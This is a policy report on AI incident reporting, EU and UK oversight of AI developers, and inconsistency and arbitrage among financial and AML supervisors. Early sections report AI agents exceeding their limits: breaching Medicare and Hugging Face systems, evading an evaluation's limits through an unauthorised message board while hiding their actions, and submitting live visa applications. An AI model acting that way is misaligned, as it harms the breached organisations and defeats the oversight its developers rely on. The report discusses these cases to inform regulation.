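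The bill would also require regulated organisations to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. Data centre operators and some providers of digital and IT services would also have to tell customers likely to have been affected. Business Quarter adds that the duty to report would cover serious breaches of a system's security even if the service kept running.

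None of this would help the clinic, the bank or the school much. The update that dropped qualifications changed how the model writes and involved no security failure. A developer could harm many people with such a change without causing anything that would count as an incident under a cyber law.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia is a better test of the bill. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

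Suppose the agent had broken into a hospital's patient portal in Leeds instead. The hospital must tell the ICO about a breach that puts people's personal data at risk within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The bill would add an earlier deadline for the organisations it regulates. Both duties depend on the victim noticing the breach, and it may not notice an agent that takes only a few records. The company running the agent has the logs and may find out first, but as the model's developer it currently has no general duty to tell the British government.

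A duty on developers would also need a sensible threshold, because a rule that covers only serious harm might miss the Medicare breach, which had minor effects. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold in the state's AI incident reporting law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, and infers that the existing reporting rules have important gaps.

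Incidents that do little damage are still worth reporting. An agent that breaks into a portal and takes nothing of value has shown that it can get in, and the next agent might take more. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

A rule that gives a company 24 hours to report a problem after "becoming aware" of it encourages prompt reporting but doesn't encourage the company to look for problems. If a developer first reads its agents' June logs in September, it can report a problem the next day and still meet the deadline. A reporting law for AI agents would therefore also need to specify how closely developers must monitor them.

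Chi Onwurah, chair of the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

Other governments have moved towards compulsory reporting. On 10 November, Albanese announced plans for a law that would require developers of the most advanced models operating in Australia to report incidents quickly, undergo independent evaluations and meet security standards throughout development, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

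In the United States, the demand came after Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised, so this incident too might have fallen below a threshold based on harm.

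### Models and uses under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models themselves. National authorities oversee most of the products that companies build with them, and a country may give that work to an existing regulator, such as its financial supervisor.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exemptions for some open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice,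 which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are a few months old, so it is too early to judge how the AI Office will use them.

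British regulators have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. If the clinic, the bank and the school were in Lyon, the AI Office could ask the developer what it had changed. A national authority investigating a high-risk product could also ask the AI Office for help if the developer withheld information about the model, and the AI Office would have to pass on whatever it considered relevant within 30 days.

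The AI Office might still be unable to order a fix. An update that makes summaries less careful may not break any of the developer's duties, since the developer's documents could be in order and the risk could be well short of systemic. Summarising letters or notes may also not count as a high-risk use. The EU has settled who is responsible for the model and who can get the evidence, but it has not made developers generally responsible for how well their models work.

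Supervising models separately from their uses also splits the oversight of companies that make both, such as OpenAI, which develops models and sells ChatGPT. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would address this by putting the AI Office in charge of most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include AI in products covered by their own safety laws. The AI Office would also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A general chatbot like the one that advised the woman in Leeds would therefore usually have one supervisor for both the model and the product, at least under the AI Act.

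The Omnibus also delays the main duties for high-risk uses, which were to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the EU is in nearly the opposite position to Britain. It can enforce rules on model developers, but many of its new rules on the use of models do not yet apply, although older laws on data protection and medical devices still do.

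### Reaching developers through the financial system

British financial regulators can supervise some suppliers directly. Banks depend on a few cloud companies and other non-financial technology firms, and a failure at one could stop payments at many banks at once. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

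The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make rules for the services the supplier provides to financial firms. They can also demand information, commission an expert review and direct the supplier to do or stop doing something. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, and must report serious incidents to the regulators and to the firms that use its services. Parliament has therefore already granted regulators several powers over these suppliers that they lack over AI developers.

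The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The EU has a similar regime for finance and moved faster, naming 19 suppliers in November 2025. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models.

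If the Treasury designated the developer in the earlier example, the FCA could ask it for its test results without going through the bank. But the legal test for designation concerns the financial system as a whole, and a helpline that fails to mention interest is unlikely to threaten that. Regulators would have a stronger case if dozens of banks used the same model to detect fraud and an update caused it to miss a common type.

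The regime also covers only services to financial firms. A clinic or a school might benefit if the developer corrected the model for everyone, but neither could ask the FCA to take up its case. Copying the regime for health and education would give one developer several supervisors, each demanding the same test results. It would be simpler for one body to collect the evidence about the model and share it with the rest, much as the AI Office can.

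### Whether regulating uses is enough

The case against regulating models themselves begins with the 2023 white paper's point that risk depends on context, which Rough also finds in debates on AI safety. A model that leaves qualifications out of its summaries is only a nuisance for football reports but a hazard for hospital letters. A developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and a clinic using it knows far more about its patients than the developer does.

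Supporters can also point out that deployers can protect themselves. The clinic could require a doctor to read the original letter before changing a prescription, and the bank could end every answer on payment holidays with a fixed warning about interest. Either precaution would work with any model, whatever the developer changed. If regulators insist on this sort of care, deployers will prefer suppliers that give notice of updates and share test results, and developers will have to compete for their business.

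Supervising developers could also lead them to delay or withhold models in Britain, which has no leading general-purpose developer of its own. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are some evidence that regulation slows access, but Britain had no law on general-purpose models when its releases were delayed or withheld. The EU's rules for models therefore account for at most the four-percentage-point difference, and other European laws may explain some of that.

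The argument from deployers' precautions works for large, careful businesses. A bank has staff who can test a new version and lawyers who can negotiate a contract, and the FCA will ask questions if they do not. The deputy head has neither, which is why the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted the duty to prevent harm to fall on those best able to prevent it. Requiring thousands of schools to test each update would also be wasteful when the developer could test it once, though each school would still need to check that the product suited its own purpose.

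Regulating the uses of AI helps least when a model has not been deployed in any sector. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation. They got past the limits of the test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and took steps to conceal what they were doing. No clinic, bank or school had deployed them, so sector regulators had no deployer to contact.

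## Inconsistent standards among supervisors

Firms that do have a regulator can still fare very differently for the same conduct. There are three possible reasons:

- Different rules: the law asks different things of the firms, or gives their supervisors different powers.
- Different application: the supervisors share a rule but interpret it, check it or punish breaches of it differently.
- Different risks: the firms themselves differ, and the supervisors respond to that.

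The Money Laundering Regulations require firms to write down their money-laundering risks. For never doing so, a bookkeeper with 30 local clients might get a warning letter, while a law firm that buys London flats for offshore companies might get a £20,000 fine. The law firm's higher risk probably justifies the harsher penalty. Risk would not justify fining one bookkeeper and only warning another with much the same clients. If the supervisor that sent the warning had no power to impose fines, the difference in penalty would come from the rules.

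Uneven application of the same rule is the hardest of these differences to defend. Parliament may want different rules, and supervisors are supposed to respond to risk, but nobody intends a single rule to mean different things to different supervisors.

### Why fines are hard to compare

The number of fines depends on how many firms a supervisor inspects, how many breaches it finds and how often it fines for them:

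fines per firm = inspections per firm × breaches per inspection × fines per breach

Supervisors can issue the same number of fines while applying different standards. For example, two supervisors might each oversee 1,000 firms and issue ten fines a year. One inspects 200 firms, finds 50 breaches and fines one offender in five. The other inspects 50 firms, finds ten breaches and fines every offender. Supervisors with the same standards can also issue different numbers of fines because one has riskier firms.

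Accountancy and law show how difficult this is in practice. The table uses the 2023-24 counts published by OPBAS (2026), and its rates and shares are calculated from those counts.

| 2023-24 | Accountancy bodies | Legal bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised firms and practitioners | 33,830 | 7,564 |
| Fines | 201 | 39 |
| Fines per 1,000 supervised | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Average fine | £1,892 | £12,073 |
| Memberships cancelled | 48 | 1 |
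| Share rated high-risk | 8.4% | 4.5% |

Accountants and lawyers were about equally likely to be fined, but the average fine for lawyers was more than six times as large. Relative to their size, accountancy bodies cancelled memberships more than ten times as often as legal bodies did.

The gap in average fines between the legal and accountancy sectors is weaker evidence of inconsistent standards than it looks. In 2021-22 the average legal fine was 49 times the accountancy average, but a year later it was only twice as large. Legal bodies issue so few fines that one or two big ones can move the average. According to HM Treasury, the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued 34 of the 39 legal fines in 2023-24. Those averaged about £13,400, while the other five averaged about £3,200, not far above the accountancy figure. Accountancy also has more sole practitioners, and a fine that would ruin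 a self-employed bookkeeper might have little effect on a large law firm.

Cancellations differ between the legal and accountancy sectors partly because some legal bodies must leave the decision to cancel a membership to an independent tribunal. But this does not obviously explain the trend. Between 2018-19 and 2023-24, cancellations fell from nine to one in the legal sector and rose from 16 to 48 in accountancy, though OPBAS saw no clear evidence that compliance differed much between the sectors. Two of the 13 accountancy bodies, the Association of Accounting Technicians and the much smaller Association of International Accountants, made 36 of the 48 cancellations.

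HM Treasury's figures for 2024-25 supply most of the terms in the formula. Accountancy bodies carried out ten reviews for every 100 businesses, and legal bodies carried out 19. Accountancy bodies judged 17% of the businesses they assessed to be non-compliant, and legal bodies 26%. For every 100 such findings, accountancy bodies issued about 41 fines and legal bodies about 28. Legal businesses were nearly twice as likely as accountancy businesses to be fined that year because their supervisors reviewed them more often and found non-compliance more often, even though those supervisors were, if anything, less ready to fine.

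Even this is approximate. The Association of International Accountants carried out 29 reviews and issued 59 fines, so many of its fines must have come from something other than a review. HM Treasury's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2025) also warns against comparing supervisors directly, since each works in a different context.

### Similar firms under different supervisors

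Comparing supervisors within one profession removes some of these differences. Solicitors do broadly similar work across the UK, under the same AML regulations, but their supervisors rate their risk very differently. In 2024-25 the Solicitors Regulation Authority rated 4% of its firms high-risk, the Law Society of Scotland 12% and the Law Society of Northern Ireland 18%. The Solicitors Regulation Authority rated 93% of its firms low-risk, compared with 19% in Northern Ireland. Regional differences in risk may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

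Some of the inconsistency comes from how supervisors score risk. The Institute of Certified Bookkeepers rated 9% of its members medium-risk in 2023-24 and none the next year. OPBAS describes a legal body whose AI model gives every new firm a medium rating by default, because collecting enough data for a better rating can take two years. OPBAS's earlier report, *Anti-Money Laundering Supervision by the Legal and Accountancy Professional Body Supervisors* (2024), covered assessments of nine bodies, many of which could not clearly justify the ratings they gave. Supervisors use these ratings to help decide which firms to inspect.

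Supervisors also respond differently to the breaches they find. In 2024-25 the Law Society of Northern Ireland carried out 214 reviews among its 423 firms, judged about a quarter of the firms it assessed to be non-compliant and issued three fines totalling £4,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority carried out 864 reviews among 5,569 firms, judged 31% non-compliant and issued 86 fines totalling £1.5 million. The Northern Irish body did take 63 formal actions, but it rarely chose to fine.

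Two accountancy bodies of nearly the same size show a similar contrast. In 2023-24 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants took 33 formal actions and 319 informal ones, such as sending guidance or reminders. The Association of Accounting Technicians took 82 formal actions and only five informal ones. However, it had reported 166 informal actions the year before, so it may have changed what it counts.

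Some of the variation reflects disagreement about what supervision is for. In its *Anti-money laundering supervision report*, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the largest PBS, describes itself as an "improvement regulator" that helps firms maintain high standards. OPBAS accepts that supervisors should help their members but thinks some rely on this too much. In the more extreme cases, when a firm lacks a required document, its supervisor supplies a template, and the firm becomes compliant by filling it in.

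What counts as an inspection can also vary between supervisors. Some let members choose which client files to submit, while others select files at random. When one accountancy body found that a member could not show evidence of its client checks, the body asked to see only about 1% of the client risk assessments and then took the member's word that it had fixed the problem. A firm with failings could therefore pass one supervisor's inspection when it would have failed another's.

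This is fairly strong evidence that supervisors apply the same regulations differently, but they were supervising different firms, and a Belfast solicitor's breaches may have been less serious than a London firm's. The cleanest test would be to have two supervisors inspect the same firm.

### The same bank under alternating supervisors

American bank supervision comes close to such a test. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork led the two supervisors to take turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

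*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations to compare state and federal supervisors between 1996 and 2010. Both end every examination with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), which combines scores for capital, the quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. They alternate on a fixed schedule, so neither should systematically arrive when a bank is doing badly. If they applied the scale the same way, each would make about half of the downgrades.

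Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal visit and recover somewhat after a state one. The gap appeared in all six scores and was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits when it was the federal supervisors' turn to examine them, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, which suggests that the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

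Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the arrangement is a sensible division of labour, like seeing a nurse for routine checks and a doctor now and then, because a nurse would not keep reversing the doctor's diagnosis. They also found that when rotation replaced a system in which both supervisors oversaw a bank at the same time, ratings improved and banks reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks outside the scheme. They attribute this to the stricter supervisor losing influence when it came only every other time.

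The gap between federal and state ratings may have had serious consequences. It was wider in states where more banks failed and where banks repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. An individual bank whose past ratings gap was wider by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) was 40% more likely to get into severe difficulty later.

These findings do not prove that leniency caused the failures, because state supervisors were most lenient where unemployment was high, and banks in those places would have struggled anyway. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading needs further assumptions, although their result for individual banks held when they allowed for each bank's earlier ratings. The evidence that supervisors differed is much stronger than the evidence that leniency caused harm, but it applies mainly to healthy banks because, according to slides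 from the policy school Columbia SIPA (2026), rotation stops for troubled ones. One of the four authors also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, though this is unlikely to have affected which supervisor made a downgrade.

State supervisors seem to have been softer because they worried more about the local economy and because some lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for two other explanations, corruption and the hope of jobs at the banks. British AML supervision also has supervisors with competing interests and uneven resources. A professional body depends on its members, and OPBAS still finds some bodies too focused on members' interests. Spending on AML supervision in 2022-23 ranged from £73 to more than £1,000 per supervised member, according to OPBAS.

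A single supervisor would remove differences between supervisory bodies but not those between its own staff. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied the personal discretion of American bank examiners. An earlier version, *Noisy Experts?*, reported that an examiner's identity helped to predict a bank's rating. Banks that were assigned a tougher examiner raised capital and cut lending for years.

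However, the examiners' discretionary ratings predicted a bank's later decline better than a simple model that used only hard data. Accuracy improved when the researchers moderately limited the weight examiners could give to the subjective parts of a rating. For AML, this suggests that supervisors should agree on how much each type of failing counts and let inspectors judge how serious the failing is in a particular firm.

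### One AI model under three regulators

AML supervisors already face a small version of the AI problem. Many accountants and lawyers buy software to help them check their clients. The companies that make it generally fall outside AML supervision, and the professional body supervisors gave OPBAS differing views of the software's quality. It was unclear how the firms using it or their supervisors made sure that it worked.

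Regulators overseeing general-purpose AI also start from different laws. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide who gets a £5,000 loan, and a software company builds the same model into a tool that tells family doctors which hospital letters to read first. The FCA regulates the lender, the medicines regulator (MHRA) regulates the software company if its tool counts as a medical device, and the ICO oversees both because both use personal data. In outline, they require the following.

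| | FCA: the lender | MHRA: the maker of the letter tool | ICO: anyone using personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | No set test for the model. The lender must check that borrowers can afford their loans and monitor how customers fare | Clinical evidence before sale. An outside body checks all but the lowest-risk devices | A written assessment of the risks to people before any high-risk use |
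| Explanation | Information that customers can understand, but no specific duty to explain a model's decision | Instructions that tell the user what the tool is for and where its limits are | People must be able to learn about significant automated decisions and the logic behind them |
| Human review | No general requirement, but the lender must investigate complaints | Depends on how the maker intends people to use the tool | A right to it, if nobody was meaningfully involved in a significant decision |

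The difference in testing mostly fits the risk. If the tool ranks a letter about a suspected cancer last, the patient may lose months and cannot get them back. A lender can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused or write off the debt if it lent too much, although the borrower may have suffered in the meantime. It makes sense to demand evidence before sale in medicine and to rely more on monitoring in lending.

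The scope of the medical rules fits less well because it depends on the maker's stated purpose. If one company sold the letter tool as a medical aid and another sold the same tool as office software, a mistake would be equally dangerous in both, but only the first would clearly need clinical evidence.

Standards also differ within finance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks for financial soundness, expects banks that use their own models to calculate their capital to have those models checked by people independent of the builders. This expectation also covers the banks' other models, including those that decide on loans. A non-bank lender can make the same £5,000 loan as one of these banks without meeting it. The stricter treatment fits the risk to the financial system, since a large bank's failure does more damage, but an applicant faces the same harm from a bad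 model whichever lender uses it.

The rules on explanation vary with the audience. A doctor can use instructions about a tool's limits to decide when to distrust it, while a rejected borrower needs to know what counted against her. The FCA's rules alone might leave her without that information, but the lender must also comply with data protection law. In this case, having two regulators protects her more than either would alone.

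Differences in the rules on human review are the hardest to justify by risk. Under data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a person subject to a significant automated decision can have someone review it. This right depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, not on how much harm a mistake could do. If software alone refuses the loan, the applicant can ask for a human review. But if a receptionist at the doctor's surgery has two hours to approve the tool's ranking of 200 letters, or 36 seconds for each, the surgery could argue that a person made every decision. The patient would then have no right to a review, although she has more to lose than the loan applicant.

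The ICO could reply that 36 seconds is not meaningful involvement. The MHRA might be satisfied if the tool's instructions told staff to check each letter, and the FCA might care only whether customers were being harmed. Each answer would be reasonable under that regulator's law, but a company selling one product to lenders and surgeries would have to work out what each of the three regulators counts as adequate checking.

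Most of these differences are in the rules. It is much harder to tell whether AI regulators also apply shared ideas differently, because there are no annual figures like those for AML. The closest thing to a common rule is the 2023 white paper's list of five principles, which includes fairness. The ICO treats fairness largely as using people's data in ways they would reasonably expect. The FCA looks at how a firm treats its customers and the EHRC looks at discrimination, so a lending model could satisfy one regulator but not another.

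The regulators could test this without new powers. Each could assess the same file, containing the lender's test results, its letters to customers and a sample of refused applications. They could then compare what they would have told the firm to change and, where they disagreed, check whether their laws required the difference.

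## Regulatory arbitrage: choosing the easier regulator

When two supervisors treat similar firms differently, some firms may try to move to the more lenient one. Three conditions have to hold before a move is worthwhile:

- Real difference: the firm would face weaker oversight after the move.
- Open choice: the law allows the firm to change its regulator, legal label or location, and the new regulator will accept it.
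- Net gain: the firm would save more than the move costs.

### When a move pays

For a firm under an AML supervisor, the yearly cost of oversight is roughly:

yearly cost = fee + (chance of inspection × cost of an inspection) + (chance of a fine × average fine)

The firm gains from moving if:

years it expects to stay × (yearly cost now − yearly cost after the move) > one-off cost of moving

Suppose a small bookkeeping firm is comparing two professional bodies. An inspection by either would cost it £1,500 in staff time, but one body inspects far more often.

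| | Current supervisor | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | £600 | £350 |
| Inspections | 20% × £1,500 = £300 | 5% × £1,500 = £75 |
| Fines | 1% × £2,000 = £20 | 0.5% × £2,000 = £10 |
| Yearly cost | £920 | £435 |

The firm would save £485 a year. If applying to the new body and meeting its entry requirements costs £1,200, the move pays for itself in the third year. More than half of the saving comes from the lower fee. A firm that moved only for the lower fee would not be engaging in arbitrage, because a supervisor that charges less may still be strict. In this example, though, the new supervisor would also inspect the firm a quarter as often.

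A firm with something to hide gains more from moving. Suppose it earns £15,000 a year from a client whose money it cannot explain, and any inspector would make it drop the client. Its expected loss from inspections rises by £3,000 a year under the current supervisor but only by £750 under the alternative. Moving would now save £2,735 a year and pay for itself in under six months. An honest firm may not bother to move to save £485 a year, so the firms with the strongest reason to change supervisor are the ones that most need supervision.

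Fines in Britain are too small to explain much movement between supervisors. The total fines that OPBAS published for 2023-24 average about £11 per firm or practitioner in accountancy and £62 in law. These averages are only illustrative, since a solicitor cannot become an accountant just to reduce expected fines by £51 a year. Some supervisors also have trouble collecting their fines, so the expected cost is even lower.

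Inspections probably cost firms more. In the same year, accountancy bodies carried out about ten inspections for every 100 firms and practitioners, and legal bodies about twelve. If each inspection cost a firm £1,500, the average would be £146 a year for an accountancy firm and £183 for a legal one. Fees could matter even more, because the bodies' spending on AML supervision per member varies widely.

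A fine can also damage a firm's reputation, and none of these figures include that damage. But OPBAS found that enforcement decisions are hard to locate on some supervisors' websites, so a client may never learn of a fine.

### Moves between British AML supervisors

Accountants have a fairly open choice of supervisor, although each professional body has its own entry requirements. Lawyers have much less choice.

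OPBAS is concerned that people rejected by one supervisor will apply to another. Partly to prevent this, it encourages supervisors to record refusals on the Shared Intelligence Service, a database run by the FCA. If one supervisor records that it rejected a bookkeeper for concealing a fraud conviction, the next can find out before admitting her.

This works only if supervisors use the database. In 2025 its members uploaded 925 warnings, but individual organisations uploaded between one and 255 each, and the number varied widely even among bodies of similar size. OPBAS thinks differences in policy may explain some of this. When a body rarely records its refusals, the people it rejects can more easily be accepted elsewhere.

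OPBAS doesn't report how many people have moved to another supervisor after a refusal, so its warning is evidence of a risk, not of a common practice. Even a count would not by itself show that people were looking for an easier regulator. A rejected applicant may take any supervisor that will have her, without comparing how strict they are, and an established firm may change supervisor because it has started to offer tax advice. Data on how many firms moved soon after a bad inspection, and how their new supervisors then rated them, would be more informative.

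### American banks that change charter

An American bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, while a state-chartered bank answers to a state regulator and a different federal agency. A bank that switches charters therefore replaces all of its supervisors at once, and it normally needs only the new regulator's permission.

The OCC and most state banking departments charge the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank switches to another regulator. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. A regulator that depends this heavily on one bank has a reason to keep it happy.

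Rosen counted 2,298 changes of main federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. About 11% of banks changed at least once. A third of the changes followed mergers, in which banks with different regulators often had to settle on one. Banks made others for ordinary commercial reasons. Chase, for example, changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance.

Excluding banks that had recently merged, Rosen found that profits generally rose or stayed the same after a bank switched regulators. Banks held less capital relative to their assets, but their risk of failure did not seem to increase. Rosen concluded that competition among regulators had done some good and found no sign of a race to the bottom.

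A regulator that objects less is not necessarily a weaker one. *Is Three a Crowd* (Rosen 2003) had already suggested that some bank examiners want a "quiet life" and discourage anything that would give them extra work or expose them to blame. Suppose a cautious bank that lends to farms wants to start lending to small shops, and its examiner objects mainly because farm loans are easier to check. The bank might do better under an examiner who understands shops, and the public would lose nothing.

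Evidence from bank ratings is less reassuring. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) studied examinations of small and medium-sized banks between 1993 and 2012, all rated on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Among national banks rated 3, about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter improved at their next examination, compared with a third of those that stayed. Among state banks rated 3, half of those that switched to a national charter improved, compared with a third of those that stayed.

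Banks improved their ratings both by moving to state supervisors and by moving away from them, so regulators may go easier on newcomers than on the banks they already supervise. If state supervisors were simply softer, banks should have gained only by moving to them.

But regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the banks that managed to switch may have been in better shape than their ratings suggested. Rezende dealt with this by using regulators' fees, which vary with a bank's size and sometimes jump at a particular size. New York's fees, for example, rise sharply once a bank has $50 million in assets. A bank that switches because it has crossed such a threshold does so for a reason unrelated to the rating it expects.

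With this method, switching cut a national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse from about 12% to almost zero, and a state bank's from about 14% to almost zero. A simpler comparison gave smaller falls, to 5% for national banks and 4% for state banks. Rezende found that the difference came mostly from the statistical model's assumptions and not from the fees, so the smaller estimates are probably more reliable.

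A good rating was also a less reliable sign of a bank's safety if the bank had recently changed regulator. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks with a rating of 2, failures were about 50% more common for switchers. This does not prove that switching caused the failures, because banks that switch may differ in other ways.

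Rosen's more favourable results end in 2003, before the financial crisis exposed many weak banks. Rezende also reads Rosen's data as showing more failures among banks that switched after 1991, although Rosen did not blame the switch for those failures. Both accounts could be right if most switches were harmless and a minority of risky banks switched to escape scrutiny.

Colonial Bank looks like one of that minority. It switched from a national to a state charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to lower the bank's rating, and failed in 2009. The OCC believed its findings had prompted the switch.

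Switching regulators can also help a bank even if the new regulator is no more lenient, because it has to start again. Silverton Bank became a national bank in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had already found significant weaknesses. The OCC did not complete a full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the previous one, although the limit was 12 months. It then gave Silverton the worst possible rating, and the bank failed the next year. An OCC official said that when the agency set the rating for another bank, Vineyard, it had not known about some of the previous regulators' measures.

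### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

The most famous switch involved Countrywide Financial, then the biggest mortgage lender in the United States. In November 2006 it announced that it wanted to turn its bank into a thrift, a savings bank that concentrates on home loans. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would then replace the OCC and the Federal Reserve as its regulator. The OTS approved the change, which was to take effect on 12 March 2007, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide thrift conversion OK'd*.

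Countrywide said it wanted one regulator instead of two, and one that specialised in housing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006), the analyst Mark Agah said another advantage was that new international rules would require thrifts to hold much less capital than banks. The company may well have wanted both advantages. Both can save a lender money, but only the lower capital requirement leaves the public more exposed if the lender's loans go bad.

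The OTS also had a reason to welcome Countrywide. UPI (2008), citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the agency depended on fees and competed with other regulators for large firms. By the time of that report, the government had seized three of the largest lenders under the OTS: IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey. Scott Polakoff, the agency's deputy director, said the OTS had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

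Countrywide made many of its riskiest loans before the OTS became its regulator, and it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America within a year of the switch. The switch can therefore explain only a small part of its losses. But a troubled lender was able to choose its regulator, and that regulator stood to earn more by accepting it.

Rezende found that American banks could improve their ratings by changing charter. The free-market Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition between Regulators* objects that Northern Rock, the British bank that collapsed in 2007, had no choice of regulator. That example shows that banks can fail under a single supervisor, but it doesn't answer Rezende's finding.

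Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act also generally bars a bank from changing charter while it is under a serious enforcement order.

### A bank that switched during an AML order

In May 2026 regulators made an exception for United Texas Bank. A 2023 examination had found serious weaknesses in its AML controls, particularly for foreign banks and cryptocurrency customers. In August 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking ordered the bank to fix them. Fifteen months later, with that order still in force, the bank applied to the OCC for a national charter.

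The act allows such a move if the new regulator draws up a plan to deal with the problems and the old regulators do not object within 30 days. Neither the Texas department nor the Federal Reserve (2026) objected. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) approved the switch on condition that the bank accept a new order "substantively similar" to the old one within three business days of converting.

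Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr disagreed. In *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026), he argued that the law exists to stop "charter shopping" and that the bank had given no compelling reason for an exception. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar case in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Regulators had agreed in 2012 that exceptions should be rare and generally go to banks that had already fixed most of their problems or had new owners or managers. Warren saw no sign that United Texas Bank qualified.

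When an order follows a bank to its new regulator, it removes much of the gain from moving, because the bank still has to do the work it requires. The new order from the OCC (2026) cites the same significant deficiencies as the old one, but Warren noted that it appears to leave out the old order's separate requirements on corporate governance, including the qualifications of board members. On the other hand, the OCC required the bank to sign standard agreements with its foreign bank customers before converting. These agreements had to disclose any other banks using the accounts and limit their number.

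Fees are an unlikely motive, since national banks generally pay more than state banks. But the OCC had recently cut its main charge by 30% for all but the largest banks, according to American Banker's *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters*. The bank may mainly have wanted to grow, as its president presented the move as a way to reach "the national banking stage".

The old order ended on 2 September, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The bank may now face weaker oversight, depending on how strictly the OCC enforces the new order.

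### Malta and Europe's crypto licences

Cryptocurrency firms in the EU can choose which member state licenses them, much as American banks can choose between regulators within one country. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. A firm licensed in Malta, which has about half a million people, can therefore serve a market of some 450 million.

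All the national authorities apply the same regulation, as Britain's AML supervisors do, so a firm cannot escape the rules by choosing another country. But it may still find an authority that scrutinises it less. If it chooses Malta, for example, and customers in France lose money as a result, the Maltese authority bears little of the cost.

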